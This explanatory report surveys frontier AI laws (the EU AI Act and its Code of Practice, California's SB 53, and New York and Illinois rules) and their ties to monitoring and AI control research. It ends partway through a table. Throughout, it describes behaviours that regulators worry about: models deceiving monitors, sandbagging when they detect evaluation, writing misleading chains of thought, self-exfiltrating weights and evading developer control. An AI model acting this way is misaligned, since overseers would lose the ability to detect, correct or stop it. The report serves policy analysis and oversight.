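# Government regulation of advanced AI and its relation to research on monitoring and control

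## What governments regulate and what monitoring and control research studies

Government regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, official codes and government agreements that apply to the companies building the most capable AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding rules since 2024, and members of the United States Congress have drafted a national law. The rules address two dangers. One is that people may use a model to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The other is that a model may do harm that nobody asked for, for instance by evading its developer's control or deceiving the staff who monitor it.

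Two fields of technical research are relevant to these rules. Monitoring researchers look for ways to detect harmful behaviour while a model is running. AI control researchers look for safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model worked against its developer's wishes. Legislators have begun to write both fields' concerns into law, so it matters how developed the methods are.

### Frontier models and agents

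These companies make general-purpose AI, which means models that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, unlike a narrow system that might only play chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses nearly the same definition. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, so a legislator who wants to put "among the most capable" into a statute has to find something that a court can measure.

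Developers increasingly offer these models as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. Software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies a memory, a browser and other tools. Agents matter to regulators because they can delete a file or send a payment before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does nothing until a person acts on it.

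### Training compute as a legal threshold

Most frontier AI laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. During training, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

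That factor of ten changes how many models are above the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine frontier AI laws and proposals. It cites public estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, explains why legislators like compute thresholds. Engineers have fairly settled methods for measuring compute, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure from outside. Developers can also estimate compute before building a model, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists.

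But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. When someone finds a better training method, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations yields a model as capable as one that once took 10^26.

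The speed of the drift is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. If the yearly factor is g, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. It will fall from California's threshold to the EU's, which is ten times lower, in log 10 / log g years, or about 25 months at the low estimate and under 7 months at the high one. The high estimate deserves some caution because it comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis that fits a separate trend to each level of capability and then averages the trends with subjective weights. Even at the low estimate, two years from now a training run just under a fixed threshold will achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. If the trend continues, dangerous training could eventually move to small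 computing clusters that no authority watches.

Developers can also add capability after training compute is counted. They can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no threshold regime that imposes a duty based on this computation. They can also train a small model to imitate a stronger one, or fine-tune an existing model on special data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

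Researchers disagree about whether and how to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some defend well-designed thresholds, some would drop them, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. The California report takes the last view, which seems the soundest. Compute is a tolerable way to decide which companies must look for danger, but a poor measure of the danger itself. Legislators have partly accepted this. California reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold.

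### From company promises to law

For most of 2023 and 2024, the rules for frontier developers were voluntary. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, when OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (CSIS now counts 20 signatories). Each promised to publish a frontier AI framework stating how it assesses and reduces severe risks and when it will deploy or withhold a model. The signatories also pledged to withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges in December 2024.

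Many of the resulting frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security and closer monitoring. Enforcement was the weak point. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled, and notes that the frameworks have no standardised outside audit. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave its best-performing company, Anthropic, a B minus. Anthropic did later honour the pledge to hold back when, in April 2026, it limited its model Mythos to vetted organisations because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. As CSIS points out, no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided otherwise.

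Binding rules arrived in stages. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice setting out how frontier developers can comply followed in 2025. The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in September and December 2025, respectively, and Illinois approved its own bill in 2026. The American laws adopted the companies' practice of publishing frameworks and made it enforceable. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that SB 53 legally binds large developers to the commitments in their published frameworks. An awkward consequence is that developers can comply with a vague framework more easily than a precise one.

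### Kinds of obligation

Laws and proposals for frontier AI draw on a fairly short list of duties and powers.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes how it handles severe risks. | SB 53 makes large developers post their frameworks online. |
| Binding risk framework | The developer must do what its framework promises. | California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. |
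| Incident reporting | The developer reports certain events by a deadline. | The EU Code allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. |
| Outside audit | An independent assessor examines the developer or its models. | Illinois's S.B. 315 makes third-party evaluation mandatory. |
| Pre-release testing | A government body or another outsider tests a model before the public gets it. | Five developers have voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
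| Licensing | The developer needs official permission to build or release a model. | OpenAI advocated this in 2023. |
| Emergency stop powers | Someone must be able to shut a model down, or an authority can order it. | California's S.B. 1047 required a shutdown capability; the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. |

Legislatures have adopted duties near the top of the table more often than those near the bottom, largely because of industry opposition. CSIS finds that all nine texts it compares include safety frameworks and their publication. Mandatory outside evaluation was added to the bills that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act but later removed, and New York's legislators also removed a ban on deploying high-risk models.

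The duties also depend on research to different degrees. A company can publish a framework whatever the state of research, but it can report an incident only if it notices one. Auditors and government testers need tests whose results they can trust, and a licensing authority needs some agreed level of acceptable risk. A shutdown order works only if somebody can reach every running copy of the model, which is impossible once a developer has released the weights for anyone to download.

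### Loss of control and internal use

Loss of control, one of the newer legal concerns, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. People might cede control gradually by relying on AI for more and more decisions, or a system might actively undermine the measures meant to contain it. Each law defines the scope differently. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or users.

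There is still little evidence on how likely loss of control is. In the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of the component abilities, such as evading oversight and conducting cyberattacks, but judge that these were not yet enough for a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, is more sceptical and finds most components only weakly plausible. It still recommends continued monitoring as models grow more autonomous, so even the sceptical reading supports a duty to watch for early signs, though it gives less support to more burdensome measures. Governments differ in their priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while CAISI concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

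Internal use means use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight. By 2026 they were using them across the organisation, including to develop new models and to automate safety evaluations. A rule that takes effect only on release does not cover this earlier use. SB 53 partly covers it by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

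### Monitoring and AI control as research fields

A company can monitor a model by screening its inputs and outputs, for instance with a filter that blocks requests for weapon-making instructions or the answers to them. If the model is an agent, the company can also log its actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes, and flag anything unusual. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see, especially the chain of thought.

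In tests, monitoring research measures how much of the harmful behaviour a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. In daily use, monitors produce logs and alerts that a developer can use to reconstruct an incident. Both kinds of evidence have limits. Content filters are very effective at reducing accidental harm and casual misuse but less effective against determined attackers. Chains of thought do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. In experiments, models have justified an answer with a logical argument when they had relied on a hint they were not supposed to use. A model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning instead. Adding a human reviewer helps in some settings, but people tend to trust automated systems too much and cannot keep up with millions of conversations.

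AI control researchers study what would happen if alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, had failed without anyone noticing. (The Singapore Consensus also uses "control" more broadly, for any monitoring and intervention after a system has been built.) They aim to combine monitors, restrictions on access and human review so that even a capable, uncooperative model could not cause serious harm, and they try to estimate how likely this combination is to work. A developer can use such estimates in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

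The qualifier about the setting matters because a result for one model with one set of tools may not transfer to the next. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do, and Bengio and colleagues state in the Singapore Consensus that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst cases. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, further weakens the evidence. As companies hand more of the supervision to AI systems, someone must verify those systems too.

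### What a law can ask of the research

A law can require a developer to detect, report or prevent something only as far as methods exist for doing so. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a model's deceptive subversion of their controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, within 15 days of discovering it. Discovery depends on monitoring, so a developer with poor monitors may find nothing to report and look the same to the regulator as a developer whose model behaves well.

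*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: scientists lack consensus, frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, or existing knowledge is not applied. Legal duties can help most with the third kind. The Singapore Consensus holds that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and that market incentives alone did not get companies to use them. Where the science is unsettled, a legal mandate may produce documents that look complete but provide little evidence.

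Law can still change the science over time. A company that must report certain events has a reason to pay for better ways of detecting them, and its reports may contain data that outside researchers could not gather themselves. Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers for transparency and reporting rules that generate evidence about frontier systems. They model shared incident reporting on aviation, where competing manufacturers pool their accident data.

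## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act are relevant to monitoring and control. One applies to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The other applies to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or the administration of justice, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them. The Act separates models from systems because a model needs other parts, at least an interface, before anyone can use it. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, an agent usually falls into both categories because it contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system.

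The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. The human oversight duty was due to begin the same day for many of the systems it covers, but legislators postponed it to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, EU law applies to agents mainly through its rules on the models they use.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the Act's definition of the term. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build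 on the model.

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out several ways a model can come under these rules. Technical evaluation may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The simplest way is for its training compute to exceed 10^25 operations. The Commission must amend this threshold when technical progress requires it.

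By late July 2026 it had not done so, although the experts who drafted the safety part of the Code had urged it a year earlier to narrow the rules' scope. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints with the Code, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. CSIS cites public estimates that about eighteen had passed it by May 2026.

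Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under a separate provision, they must notify the Commission when they expect a model in training to fall into this category. These duties are in addition to those for every general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

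### The Code's legal status and its signatories

The Code of Practice specifies which dangers to look for, how good an evaluation must be and how many days a company has to report an incident, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with contributions from more than a thousand stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all developers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only those whose models carry systemic risk.

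Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard). The article attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, although Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the Code as providing one too. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the Code, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory has a strong argument that it complies but is not immune from enforcement.

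Signing the Code still has considerable practical advantages. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission confirms that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. As of September 2026, the page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

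Meta refused to sign the Code and has publicly opposed it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. Article 55 still applies to companies that do not sign. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, without an agreed template. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright, because it did not sign those chapters.

### Identifying risks and evaluating the model

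Under the safety chapter, a signatory first writes a frontier AI framework that covers all its models. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. It must then give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. The framework must also include forecasts of when the company will build a model that reaches its next level of risk. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as whenever training compute reaches a certain amount. Before release, it assesses the model fully.

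That assessment starts with a list of risks. Companies have to search for risks particular to their model, but the Code also names four that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals and the model creating or improving other AI on its own. An appendix adds warning signs for developers to consider, such as a model's ability to recognise tests or evade human oversight and its tendency to collude with other models. These are close to the behaviours that control researchers study. Signatories must write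 out scenarios for each risk, including loss of control.

Next, the company gathers evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". The rules for the underlying tests are stricter. Results must be reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. Testers must use the best available techniques to draw out what the model can do, match the skill of likely misusers, and give the model the tools it will have in real use. They need adequate access, which may include the model's chains of thought, its internal activations and a version with most safeguards removed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

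The Code also addresses evaluation awareness. The Future of Life Institute edition's glossary counts as deception "a model's detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this. Throughout the chapter, "state of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve without any change to the text. But where researchers have no reliable method, as is roughly the case for evaluation awareness, a company can comply by using an unreliable one.

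### Outside evaluators and monitoring after release

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. Evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company may go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, judged by benchmark scores and known differences in behaviour and safeguards.

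Under the second exception, a model can serve as the safe reference even if it never went through the full assessment, provided that it was on the market before the Code was published, the company knows it well, and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This should matter little for new frontier models, which are almost by definition more capable than the reference models, but it could exempt many smaller releases.

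After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chains of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is valuable to researchers because safeguards can hide dangerous abilities, and final answers may not show the reasoning behind them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. Again, a company may withhold evaluators' access to a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

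The company itself must also monitor the model from release to retirement. The Code's examples of methods include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding flaws, keeping privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, and monitoring features that outsiders can't see, such as "hidden chains-of-thought". If the company builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

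Monitoring under the Code is broader and slower than what control researchers mean by the word. Its main purpose is to check whether a company's risk assessment still holds, rather than to catch an agent before it deletes a database. The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and a company may choose among the listed methods. A signatory could probably comply without monitoring its model's reasoning in real time.

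### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The chapter constrains signatories mainly through the decision they make after the assessment. They commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.

The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. For example, a cyber tier might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company must then add a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves, or someone or something circumvents the safeguards.

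Capability tiers suit weapons and hacking better than loss of control. A model that could evade its developer poses this risk only if it also tends to do so or someone induces it to. The Code allows companies to include such tendencies in a tier but does not require it. There is a reasonable case for leaving this optional, since tests of what a model can do are more mature than tests of what it would do when it detects no monitoring. But it means that a company can keep releasing models above a worrying capability tier only by arguing that its safeguards work, which requires evidence about monitoring and control. The Code does not specify how strong this evidence must be or how wide the safety margin should be.

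### Safeguards, chains of thought and the model's weights

The Code requires safeguards that are "appropriate", including under deliberate attack, and lists several options. Companies can filter training data, screen inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse, or release it first to vetted users. Two of the listed options concern chains of thought. Companies can remove training data that could teach the model to write misleading reasoning, and they can use "emerging" methods to make the reasoning transparent.

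The same entry on emerging methods mentions "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations", which is very close to a description of AI control. This is an example that signatories do not have to adopt, but their evaluations must examine how far safeguards "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The more a company's decision depends on those safeguards, the deeper the evaluation must go. A company that relies on a monitor to justify a release must therefore check whether the monitor can fail, even though the Code does not require it to build one.

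Signatories also have a modest duty to disclose when a model's reasoning becomes harder to read. Their reports to the AI Office must describe material changes in the risk landscape, and the Code gives a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans as an example. The reports must also explain the limits of the signatories' safeguards. The Code's example here is a problem familiar to monitoring researchers: training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot.

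The Code is much more concrete about securing a model's weights. Signatories must protect them at least against insiders and against criminal groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure. The listed measures include a register of every stored copy, strong encryption, and limits on who can use the weights. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights, and it does not apply to models weaker than one that anybody can already download.

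The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats. Companies must therefore guard against sabotage by models and against "self-exfiltration", in which a model gets its own weights out of secure storage. To prevent self-exfiltration, the Code prescribes sandboxes, which are computing environments that cut a program off from the rest of the network. Sandboxing is the closest thing in the chapter to a binding control measure. The chapter also calls for frequent red-teaming, or simulated attacks, to find gaps in network and physical security, but it doesn't specify that the attacker should be the sandboxed model.

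### Model reports and incident deadlines

By the time it releases a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report justifying the release. The report must state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and include full evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. Companies must publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

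The Code sets separate reporting deadlines for serious incidents. These run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
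| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any failure of safeguards. Signatories commit to keeping relevant records beforehand because, as the drafters point out, this information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident. This is also a good practical reason to log what agents do.

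Logs may not show who or what was responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent's harmful act can result from the interaction of a model, outside tools and a customer's settings, with several companies each holding part of the evidence. The timetable also leaves a gap for monitoring research, because no deadline applies if a model deceives its monitors but causes none of the listed harms. The company may have to update its model report after such a near miss, whereas California's SB 53 treats some deception of this kind as reportable in itself.

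### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, developers had to comply but the European Commission could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require risk mitigation and impose fines. It can also request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission says these powers are for cases where its regular discussions with developers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", are not sufficient. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

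*Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps a fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The company has a right to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

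Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a company mitigate a systemic risk only if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk. It may first open a structured dialogue with the company, and can make any commitments the company offers there legally binding. The power to request mitigation therefore depends on technical evidence, and if a model behaves well because it recognises the Commission's test, the evaluation may never raise the required concern.

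Staffing is another constraint, because a regulator that depends on evaluations needs people who can judge their quality. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, just short of its target of 140, and only some worked on enforcement or safety. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 implementing the Act overall. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted leading technical staff through higher pay and faster hiring.

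### Human oversight under Article 14

The Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, which are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems for use in eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

This duty does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. This was six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The rules were delayed mainly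 because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

Article 14 may cover more agents than expected. According to draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. Still, a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can keep an agent outside Article 14.

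Where the article does apply, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a form of human control that is hard to establish over agents. Agents can work faster than people can follow, delegate to other agents and act in ways that even experts struggle to explain. An emergency cut-off needs predefined triggers, and nobody can list them all for an agent that will meet new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent a payment or published a document. Close supervision also makes an agent less useful, because the point of an agent is to work without it.

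The wording supports part of this argument. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. A person can disregard software that recommends rejecting a loan application, but it is too late to do so once an agent has sent the rejection. The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", but an agent halfway through moving a company's records may have no such state.

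Other parts of the text are more flexible than the argument implies. Providers must enable these forms of oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and must match them to the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must build measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and may also specify measures for the customer to carry out. The text does not require a person to watch every step. A stop button also doesn't need a complete list of triggers, because a person can press it for an unforeseen reason if a monitor alerts them in time. A provider could also make an agent ask permission before any irreversible action, which would slow the agent but give the person a real decision to make.

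This flexibility also makes it unclear what Article 14 requires when effective oversight is hard. Its opening requirement, that people can oversee the system "effectively", has no exception for such cases. On a strict reading, a provider may not sell a high-risk agent that nobody can effectively oversee. On a lenient one, it may conclude that less oversight is "appropriate" because the agent is so autonomous. The strict reading fits better with the requirement that oversight be commensurate with autonomy, which suggests that more autonomous systems need more safeguards. But providers mostly assess their own compliance, so the lenient reading may prevail in practice unless standards or enforcement cases rule it out.

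Gardhouse and colleagues raise another problem that the qualifiers do not resolve. The deployer, the customer who runs the system, must assign competent staff, follow the provider's instructions and suspend use when serious risks appear, but it is unclear whether these duties include setting up a complex oversight arrangement. The provider often builds on another company's model and may lack the detailed information needed to explain the agent's behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code offers little on controlling agents, with no emergency stops or oversight protocols at the level of the model. The sandbox requirement is a partial exception, but it protects the model's weights and does not help a customer interrupt an agent that is misusing its legitimate access.

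## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the binding American rules for frontier developers are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. All three let developers decide how to manage severe risks, then require large developers to publish those decisions and follow them.

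### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a way to shut their models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". OpenAI's leadership also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

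The California report on frontier AI policy, which Newsom then commissioned, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill followed those recommendations and left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed the new bill on 29 September 2025.

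### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it has crossed the threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model is not covered, because it has not used that much computation itself.

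A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to these companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model they release, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident does not risk that fine. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

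The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
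- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Many small harms spread over separate incidents would not qualify either, however large the total.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it online and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. Another topic is the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and the company must also send the state regular summaries about this risk.

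SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This has some practical importance because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which KQED cites.

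Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report mainly covers basic product information, such as the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card, the document on capabilities and risks that companies often publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

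The ban on false statements gives these documents some force. A large developer must not materially mislead anyone about how it implements its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can therefore choose a low standard as long as it doesn't falsely claim to meet a higher one.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Since the penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's limit for a company of that size is 3%. For a large company, bad publicity or a wider lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

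### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about risks that a company's published documents omit. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

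SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and happens to see a monitor fail may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. But SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, under which other employees can report violations of SB 53. That law is less useful to an employee who sees a serious danger but no violation, which could easily happen because SB 53 sets so few fixed standards.

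### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Both smaller and large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds.

| Event | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or takes a model's weights without authorisation | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | It causes harm |
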